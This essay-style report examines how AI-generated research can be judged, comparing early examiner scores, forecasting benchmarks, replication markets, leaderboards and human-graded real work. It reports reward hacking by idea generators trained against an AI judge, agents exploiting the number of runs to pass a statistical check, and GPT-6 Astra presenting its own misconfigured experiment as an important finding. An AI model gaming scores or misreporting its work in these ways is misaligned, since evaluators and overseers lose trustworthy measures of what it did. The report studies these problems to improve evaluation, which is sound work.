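A treatment can also improve a surrogate while worsening the outcome the surrogate is meant to predict. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a heart drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved it because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths.

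### When developers train on the signal

Prentice's condition is especially likely to fail when developers train their systems to raise the signal, as several groups now do with predictions of research impact. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to pick the better of two papers, and a second model that learned to propose ideas with the first one's guidance. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also trains an idea generator against a learned measure of impact. Both papers report that training raised the ideas' impact ratings. In *Learning to Ideate*, the ratings came from three other AI models, so they are also an early signal and don't measure the ideas' eventual impact.

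*Debate as Reward* (2026) trained an idea generator against an AI judge and found "numerous forms of reward hacking", in which the generator raised its score without producing better ideas. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions, had several models deliberate, and tested the judge on 177 examples annotated by experts. These steps should help the judge detect the tricks in those examples, but a stronger generator may find new ones.

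Suppose an examiner's score correlates at 0.4 with eventual value before training, and training raises a system's average score by two standard deviations. An evaluator relying on that correlation would expect the value of the work to rise by 0.8 standard deviations. But if the system has only learned to write in a style the examiner likes, the true gain is zero.

Developers have reason to train their systems on the scores of any forecaster accurate enough to serve as a surrogate, so such a forecaster may not stay useful for long. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small, specially trained models could match or beat leading ones at predicting which of two ideas would do better on a test, and suggested using them to train research agents. Organisers can guard against this by keeping at least one examiner, human or AI,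 whose scores no developer has trained on. If a system's scores rise much more with an examiner its developer trained on than with the protected one, part of the rise probably doesn't reflect better research.

### Research ideas before and after somebody tried them

Two linked studies at Stanford University provide the best direct evidence on whether early judgements of AI research hold up. The first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to write one idea each for better ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as coding and factual accuracy. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked those to find the best.

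A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style so that the writing would not reveal the author. A group of 79 researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, wrote 298 blind reviews. They scored the AI ideas at 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas at 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, did not differ significantly.

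There were already reasons for caution. Most of the human authors came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. Reviewers agreed on which ideas were among the best and worst only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 66% for NeurIPS 2021 reviewers judging full papers.

The agent's ranking method is itself a surrogate that did not transfer. The researchers chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rank the ideas because it could tell an accepted conference paper from a rejected one 71.4% of the time. The same method was 53.3% accurate when they tested it against the reviewers' scores for the new ideas.

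In the second study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 19 from humans and 24 from AI, without saying where it came from. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

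| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, dropping from above them to below them each time. The final human lead is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more is much stronger than the evidence that they ended up lower.

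The reviews suggest why the scores fell. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see whether it had, and noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs that almost nobody had mentioned earlier. To a lesser extent, scores fell because AI proposals tended to promise expensive studies. Six of them included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers who ran the experiments used automatic scoring instead. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

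Another possible reason is that the AI ideas were chosen from thousands of candidates because they looked good, while each human author submitted only one idea. Such selection would tend to favour ideas that look good until they are tested in an experiment. The studies did not test this explanation.

The most worrying result for anyone relying on early scores, reported in an appendix, is that they were almost no help in predicting which projects would turn out well. The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, but with only 24 ideas the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.09. Noisy reviewing must account for some of this. If each set of average scores had a reliability of 0.5, the correlation could not be expected to exceed 0.5 even if the ideas' true quality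 had not changed.

Si and colleagues acknowledge that 43 projects is a small sample and that research on prompting may not be typical. The model was from 2024, so scores for today's systems may not fall as much. The warning about scoring untested ideas is more likely to remain valid, because it concerns what human reviewers can tell from a proposal. The "after" scores are still only reviews of a finished paper, and later use of the work could reverse them again.

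### Testing forecasts against what happened

*Proof of Time*, published in January 2026, tests whether AI models can make such early judgements using only evidence from before a cutoff date. The models forecast how other people's research will fare and do no research of their own. A high score would therefore support using a model as an early examiner, but it would not show that the model can do good research.

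The cutoff was January 2025 for all models except GPT-5.2, whose cutoff was September 2025 because its training data ran to August. The answers date from October and November 2025. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up the results. The Einstein Test takes a similar precaution by using old knowledge. In one version the models answered directly, and in another they worked as agents that could search the files and run code.

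| Subject | What the model had to forecast | Effect of working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which of four new papers would have the most citations, their order, or the range for each paper | About 10 percentage points better |
| Awards | Whether a paper was in the conference's Findings (a companion volume) or main programme, or won an Outstanding or Best award | Little change |
| Researchers | A professor's next field, or which anonymous new paper was theirs | From near zero to about two-thirds correct |
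| Leaderboards | The range in which a model's score on a test would fall | Little change, because direct answers were already near the maximum |

Across all the tasks, the agents did much better when they were allowed more steps. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of 11 models, rose from 27.2% correct with 15 steps to 55.8% with 50, and GPT-5.2 rose from 17.9% to 40.1%. Some of this improvement may have come from agents having enough steps to finish. In a sample of 1,759 runs, 28.7% reached the limit without a completed answer. The low scores therefore partly measure how efficiently an agent searches files, which has little to do with scientific judgement.

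The awards task comes closest to what a thesis examiner does, and it was among the hardest. Guessing among the four possible answers would be right 25% of the time. The best model scored 33.6%, give or take about eight points, on 122 papers from after the cutoff, which is barely better than guessing. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0%, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer.

The benchmark's headline figure is more than 30,000 instances, but its task list adds up to 1,122 distinct questions. The larger number presumably counts each question again for every model and setting. A little information also leaks past the cutoff, because the older papers in the citation files came with counts from October 2025, which could reveal which topics had become popular that year. The bigger limitation is that the new papers had been out for only a few months when the researchers counted their citations,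 so the task tests forecasts of early attention. The developers call the benchmark "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check a citation count, but it measures quality imperfectly.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies a similar cutoff to a system's own proposals. Its agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and proposed research, and the researchers compared these proposals with papers people published in 2026. The agents matched the human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete methods and plans. This comparison is available within a year, but a mismatch is not necessarily a failure, since an idea that nobody else had could be the best one.

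### How well anyone can forecast research

Other forecasts of citations have been moderately accurate at best. *MIRAI* (2026) cites an earlier system that predicted citations from a paper's text, with a rank correlation of 0.436 in computational linguistics. Forecasts also get less accurate the further ahead they look. In one set of results from *LLM4Impact* (2026), the error in predicting the logarithm of a paper's citations grew from 0.68 after one year to 0.92 after five. *SciImpact* (2026) notes that most such studies predict a single measure, and offers a benchmark that covers several kinds of impact across fields.

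Forecasts of replication are more useful for judging correctness. Researchers can make them in a prediction market, where they trade contracts that pay out if a study replicates. The price is an estimate of the probability that it will. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran markets on well-known studies in psychology and decision making. The prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, though the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.69. The correlation for earlier markets combined was 0.58. The traders were also too optimistic, expecting 70% of the studies to replicate when 57% did.

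A larger programme called SCORE tried to replicate 164 papers from the social and behavioural sciences and succeeded with 49% of them. People forecast the outcomes correctly 76% of the time with one method and 78% with another (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). The programme's three automated methods did much worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they came modestly close to the spread of human judgements but could not distinguish replicable claims from others. An AI examiner that imitates human scores could have the same weakness.

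Newer automated methods have improved, but unevenly. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, all 15 did in the second, and only eight of 15 did in the third. The third round used studies of health behaviour instead of SCORE papers, and fewer of them replicated, so forecasts that relied on the earlier rounds were too confident. The earlier claims seem not to have been comparable to the new ones, although the third round had only 41 claims.

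Experts may not be essential for every forecast. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compared prediction markets with a simple statistical measure on 70 studies. The markets had a Brier score of 0.220 and the statistical measure 0.216, both only slightly better than the 0.25 of an uninformed forecast.

### What a correlation of 0.4 is worth

Several of these forecasts have correlations near 0.4. Suppose an examiner's early scores have a correlation of 0.4 with papers' eventual value, and both follow a bell curve. The top tenth of papers by early score average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on that score. Their expected eventual value is

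$$0.4\times1.755\approx0.70$$

standard deviations above the mean. The shortlist is clearly better than a random selection, but less than half as exceptional as it looked.

With 100 papers, the examiner shortlists ten. On average, two or three of those will turn out worse than the average paper, and only two or three will be among the true top ten. If the correlation is only 0.05, as it was between scores and citations for papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014, the shortlist averages 0.09 standard deviations above the mean.

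A weak signal is more useful for comparing systems than for judging single papers, because chance errors partly cancel over many papers. Suppose one system's papers score half a standard deviation higher than another's, which forecasts a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in eventual value. With 32 papers from each system, the difference in early scores would be twice its standard error. Detecting the 0.2 difference in eventual value directly would take about 200 papers from each system and years of waiting. But averaging does not remove a scorer's preference for one system's style, so the early comparison is reliable only if Prentice's condition holds.

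### A verdict in stages

The organisers can publish a provisional verdict when the system submits its work and revise it on dates set in advance. The last column assumes a new model every four months.

| Date | Main new evidence | What the verdict can cover | Newer models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Examiners' scores, reruns and checks of the files | A provisional grade, with forecasts of correctness and use | 0 |
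| 6 months | Outside replications, reported errors and first reuse | Whether the main claims are holding up | 1 |
| 12 months | More replications, and reuse by people with no tie to the developer | A first comparison with matched human work | 3 |
| 24 months | Citations and continued use | A firmer comparison, and a test of the examiners' forecasts | 6 |
| 60 months | The longer record | The value of the work, and which early signals predicted it | 15 |

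The provisional verdict should include probabilities, because nobody can later score a word such as "promising". An examiner might write that a paper's main claim has a 70% chance of surviving 24 months without a serious refutation, and a 30% chance of being used by at least three outside groups. The organisers should also state whether the developer has trained the system on any of the signals.

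At each later date, the organisers publish the new verdict beside the old one and explain what changed. If someone refutes the main claim between dates, the organisers should revise the verdict immediately. A paper can also go unchallenged because nobody has read it, so they should write down in advance how long a paper must go without a serious challenge, and how many people must have tried to use it, before the lack of challenges counts as evidence in its favour.

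The forecasts can then correct the next provisional verdict. Suppose examiners gave each of 40 papers a 70% chance of surviving 24 months, and 22 of them, or 55%, did. The examiners' Brier score is

$$0.55\times(1-0.7)^2+0.45\times(0-0.7)^2=0.27,$$

which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. For the next system, the organisers could report a forecast of 70% from these examiners as roughly 55%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. By then six newer models will have come out, so they should first check the correction on whatever 6- and 12-month results those models' papers already have.

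## How judged work compares with leaderboards

Fixed tests are cheaper, faster, more precise and easier to repeat than expert judgement of finished work. The objections to them are mostly about validity. A leaderboard can precisely measure a small difference between two systems even if that difference doesn't matter to anyone who uses them.

### How quickly fixed tests wear out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based tests of language models and found that 29 were saturated.

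They compared the best score on each test, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. For a test with $n$ questions, their index is

$$S=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right),\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}.$$

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the first and fifth models is small compared with chance error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of $n$, where an ordinary standard error would divide by $n$, so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results.

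The choice of standard error greatly affects the index. If a test has 400 questions, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 88%, the index is 0.84, which the researchers class as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error it would be 0.03, which they class as low. When they tried the ordinary version on all 60 tests, the order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same one of five classes. The finding that some tests are much more saturated than others is therefore more reliable than the figure of nearly half.

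Older tests were more often saturated, and tests that experts put together lasted longer. Keeping the questions private seemed to help little, but this evidence is weak because only four of the 60 tests were private.

AI systems are also reaching or nearing the maximum score on new and difficult tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A saturated test may still have served its purpose, since a valid test that every leading system passes shows that they can all do the task, but many tests are not clearly valid.

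### Whether a score measures the right thing

For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. They found recurring problems in how researchers defined the ability they wanted to measure, chose tasks to represent it and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests or gave margins of error when comparing models. Epoch AI has begun to audit individual tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in a recent round it verified one, judged three flawed and had too little public information to reach a verdict on four others.

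SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected benchmark can lose its validity. Each task gives a model a real software project and a report of a problem in it. The model changes the code, and automated tests check whether the problem is fixed. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024 by having people filter out bad tasks. In February 2026 the company said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recounts. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

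These two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one fix, a model that has memorized the original fix will pass, while a model that works out a different correct fix will fail. A very high score on such a task may reflect memory more than skill.

The coding company Cognition designed FrontierCode to test whether the people who maintain a software project would merge a change into it. Maintainers reject plenty of working code, for instance because it is hard to read or changes more than it should. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) gives Anthropic's results for Fable 5 as 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the gap. Still, 95.5% would be a very poor estimate of the share of programming work the model could take over.

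Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Its scores still distinguish between models, and they measure something a software company wants to know. But merging is an early judgement, like a thesis examination, because a maintainer who accepts a change does not yet know whether it will cause trouble in two years.

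### The case for fixed tests

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they still drove progress.

The history supports Hardt. In 1987 a US defence agency's first test of speech transcription showed that the most advanced AI was no better than simple statistical methods, which helped to end a period of enthusiasm and funding. In 2012 a neural network beat every other entry in ImageNet, a contest in classifying pictures, and most of the field then took up neural networks. They had been unfashionable until then, and a panel of experts might well have marked the idea down. The score let outsiders win the argument without relying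 on the taste of established researchers. This is a good answer to Lehman and Stanley's worry that fixed objectives hide promising ideas, because it shows that fixed objectives sometimes reveal them.

A test can also rank systems correctly even when its scores are too high. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new set of ImageNet pictures as similar as possible to the old one. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, but models that had done better on the old set generally did better on the new one too, so the old scores were still useful for choosing between them. The argument is weaker for language models, because developers can train on questions much like those in a particular test, and a developer that does this more than its rivals can move up the ranking.

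Fixed tests are also cheap to repeat, although they cost more to run on the strongest models. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests. The model generated 275 million tokens (pieces of text) in all, which would cost $11,000 at Anthropic's price of $40 per million. That is less than the budget for four papers in the shadow evaluations, and the tester can run many tasks at once and have a result within days.

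Leaderboard scores have margins of error. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number, has 90% confidence intervals about three to five points wide for several earlier models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. If their intervals are similar, a two-point lead is little reason to prefer Astra. The best score has risen by 14 points a year, so two points is about seven weeks of progress. Scores can also change after publication. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart reported a score of 166 for Fable 5.1, level with a Google model.

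Some mistakes that people find in fixed tests after release are never corrected, because a correction would make old and new scores hard to compare. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues for maintaining tests the way programmers maintain software. A typical task in the current version of Terminal-Bench has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, so hidden mistakes are almost certain.

Under its scheme, the organisers reuse old results if a correction does not affect scores. If they have changed only the scoring program, they run it again on the saved work. They run the systems again only if the task itself has changed. Before any task goes into the test, a reference solution has to get full marks, an agent that does nothing has to get none, and an agent told to cheat has to fail.

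Regular repairs of this kind would fix tests that reject correct answers, as many did in SWE-bench Verified. They would not help if the test measures the wrong thing, because a task could have little to do with anyone's work even if every file were correct. Organisers of judged evaluations could also save everything for regrading, so that if an examiner turns out to be unreliable, a new one can read the same papers without rerunning the system.

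### Whether the two kinds of evidence agree

Epoch AI has compared judged work with leaderboards by giving models some of its own work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. People grade the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI was content to hand the task over to the model.

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 65%. The two models were also close together on the benchmark index, so the two methods agreed.

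In November, the benchmark index and human grading gave different results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the next versions of both models. They again roughly tied on the index, where Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

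Chance could account for some of the gap, because there were so few tasks. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average difference would then have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and a gap of 17 points would be fairly strong evidence of a real difference. If the standard deviation were 35 points, the standard error would be nearly 11, and the gap could easily be luck.

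An index can also be right on average and still mislead about a particular job. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics tests but was behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 to 167. A single average is therefore a poor guide for a mathematician or a programmer choosing a model, or for an organisation whose staff mostly write reports and make charts.

The models rank in the opposite order on GDPx, another set of realistic tasks. SemiAnalysis, a technology research company, built it with 14 data suppliers, and its 206 tasks cover fields such as chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Epoch AI's result is therefore not evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at real work in general. The choice of tasks may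 matter as much as whether a person or a program grades them.

Hand grading also lets graders see why a system failed. In the October round GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed this. In November the graders saw models reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to pick out the main finding. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to be careful with AI examiners.

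Hand grading produces misleading percentages too. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing an employee, since the models may have met the easier requirements first. They add that all of the work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it. But a high score on this scale is easier to interpret than one on most fixed tests. For example, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

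The Remote Labor Index applies the same kind of standard on a larger scale. It consists of freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications. People compare each result with a paid professional's work and decide whether it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out. Part of the rise comes from the organisers' improvements to the scaffolds.

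According to a reader of Hong and colleagues' article, there were 240 projects. If so, Fable 5 succeeded on about 38 and Opus 4.8 on about 20, a difference of roughly 2.5 standard errors. Judged work can therefore separate two systems convincingly, but this took hundreds of projects, each graded by people. Fable 5's 15.8% success rate is also far below its 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, so people who read leaderboard scores as a measure of paid work can greatly overestimate how much of it a system can do.

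### Longer tasks with an automatic score

Some evaluations, such as InnovationEval, keep automatic scoring but give the agent days instead of minutes. They test whether the agent can plan experiments, learn from the results and keep improving. Automatic scoring also avoids most of the cost of examiners.

Another is Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, whose 24-hour tasks include making a language model run faster on ordinary processors. An agent can submit as often as it likes and sees its score on one set of data each time, but its result depends on a separate, hidden set. Since the agent never learns its score on the hidden set, it can't tune its work to that data.

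The ranking depends on the average hidden score over the whole run, weighted by time:

$$\text{AUARC}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_i r_i\,\Delta t_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the hidden score of the agent's best work so far, $\Delta t_i$ is how long that work remained the best, and $T$ is the total time. Suppose one agent reaches 0.5 after an hour and never improves, while a second reaches 0.3 after an hour and 0.7 after twelve. Over the first 12 hours, the first agent averages 0.46 and the second 0.28. Over 24 hours, they average 0.48 and 0.49, so the second agent scores only slightly higher even though its final result is much better.

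Something similar happened with real models. GPT-6 Astra tended to start with a strong solution and had the higher score for about the first three hours. Fable 5.1 then overtook it, and by hour 22 Fable also had a slightly higher time-weighted average. A company that wants a quick improvement could reasonably choose a different model from one that can leave an agent running overnight, but neither company could see this difference from a single score for each model.

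Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes an even longer test on one narrow problem. Agents had to change how a small language model learns so that it reached a set accuracy in as few training steps as possible. They started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The test included 153 runs across 18 models, some lasting up to eight days. Each run had eight powerful graphics processors and no internet access.

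| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours | Steps needed at the end | Length of run in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 |

Fewer steps are better. After a day, Opus 4.8 was behind both GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Sonnet 5, but it finished ahead of them. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, though it had the longest run in the table. Prime Intellect found that Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when it compared models with equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text.

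The lower places are less certain. Prime Intellect warns that results vary widely, because both the training and the agents' decisions involve a lot of chance. For most models it started at least three runs, picked the best after 24 hours and continued that one if it looked promising. This method shows what a model can do at its best, and it favours models whose results vary widely.

The researchers learned from the records how the models approached the task, which the scores could not show. Nearly all the models found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The better models experimented more carefully, repeating doubtful results and going back to ideas that had failed earlier once the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one unlucky run or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it.

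Prime Intellect is not convinced that methods from such a contest would carry over to training real models. A long task with an automatic score can therefore show convincingly that one agent is better than another at raising that score, but someone still has to judge whether the improvement is new or useful.

### Which is easier to game

Developers can raise a fixed test score by training on similar questions, and agents can raise it by exploiting a fault in the scoring. Organisers have some defences. In earlier experiments by Prime Intellect, agents took advantage of the number of runs they could make to pass a statistical check. The company now requires eight runs from fixed starting points and an average slightly better than the official target, so an agent would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. An AI monitor also checked every run hourly and found no cheating in hundreds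 of reports.

Once the organisers of a fixed test close a loophole, it stays closed for every later system. Loopholes are harder to close in judged work, because one examiner may notice an unexpected trick and the next may miss it. Developers can also submit only the best of many papers, or train a system to write in the way examiners like. If the organisers guard against both practices, judged work probably resists cheating better than a fixed test. Otherwise it may be easier to game, because nobody can check the marks by recounting them.

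### What precision costs

Suppose two systems write research papers, and examiners would pass 20% of the first system's papers and 40% of the second's. An organiser who doesn't know this wants enough papers to detect the difference. The usual requirements are a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of finding a real one. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two pass rates and $\bar p$ is their average, the number of papers needed from each system is

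$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With pass rates of 0.2 and 0.4, this comes to about 81 papers per system. At the shadow evaluations' budget of $3,000 per paper, the organisers would need $243,000 per system for model use alone. Agents may spend less than their budget, as the first two did, but the organisers have to be ready to pay the full amount.

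The same formula applies to a fixed test with independent questions. Fixed tests are more precise only because adding a question takes much less effort than judging another piece of research.

| Pass rates to tell apart | Items per system | Cost at $3,000 each | Cost at $26.54 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 22 | $66,000 | $600 |
| 20% and 40% | 81 | $243,000 | $2,100 |
| 20% and 30% | 293 | $879,000 | $7,800 |
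| 20% and 25% | 1,094 | $3.3 million | $29,000 |

The last column uses Fable 5.2's average cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index, and most models cost less. Five-point differences are routine on leaderboards, but hardly anyone could afford to detect one that small using research papers.

If three examiners each spent two days on every paper, judging 81 papers would take 486 days of expert time, about two working years. At $500 a day, a low rate for a specialist, this would add $243,000 to the cost.

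Examiners' mistakes further increase the number of papers needed. Suppose examiners pass 80% of the papers that deserve it and 10% of those that don't. The two systems' measured pass rates would then be 24% and 38% instead of 20% and 40%, and the organisers would need about 170 papers from each. Model use alone would cost $510,000 per system.

Organisers can save money by giving both systems the same questions, so that an unusually hard question affects both equally. If only the better system would pass on 25% of the questions, and only the weaker one on 5%, about 57 questions would be enough, which would cut the cost of model use to $171,000 per system. Organisers can also ask examiners for a score, which carries more information than a pass or fail. The cheapest option is to look only for large differences. An evaluation with 22 papers per system cannot show which of two similar models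 is better, but it would usually detect a difference if one were three times as likely as the other to produce acceptable research.

### Choosing a method

| Decision | Suitable method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting from a dozen new models this week | Leaderboards for the relevant kind of work | Ignore gaps smaller than the margin of error |
| Choosing a model for a frequent task with checkable results | A private fixed test made from the buyer's own cases | Add new cases as models begin to pass them all |
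| Checking whether an update has made a system worse | The same version of a maintained fixed test, before and after | Rerun both if the tasks have changed |
| Choosing an agent for long technical projects | A long task with a hidden automatic score | Compare agents after the amount of time the buyer can allow |
| Deciding whether AI can take over part of a job | The employer's own tasks, graded by its usual standard for staff | Passing most requirements can still mean that the work is unusable |
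| Finding out whether a new ability exists at all | One or a few open-world evaluations | One success says little about how often the agent will succeed |
| Comparing two systems' open-ended research | The same questions for both, blind examiners and dozens of papers each | Small differences are too expensive to detect |
| Deciding whether to rely on a particular paper or program | Expert examination, with reruns of the code and a check of the files | The system's average score is almost irrelevant |
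| Deciding which past AI research deserved its funding | Replication, reuse and citations, compared with similar human work | The systems that produced it will be out of date |
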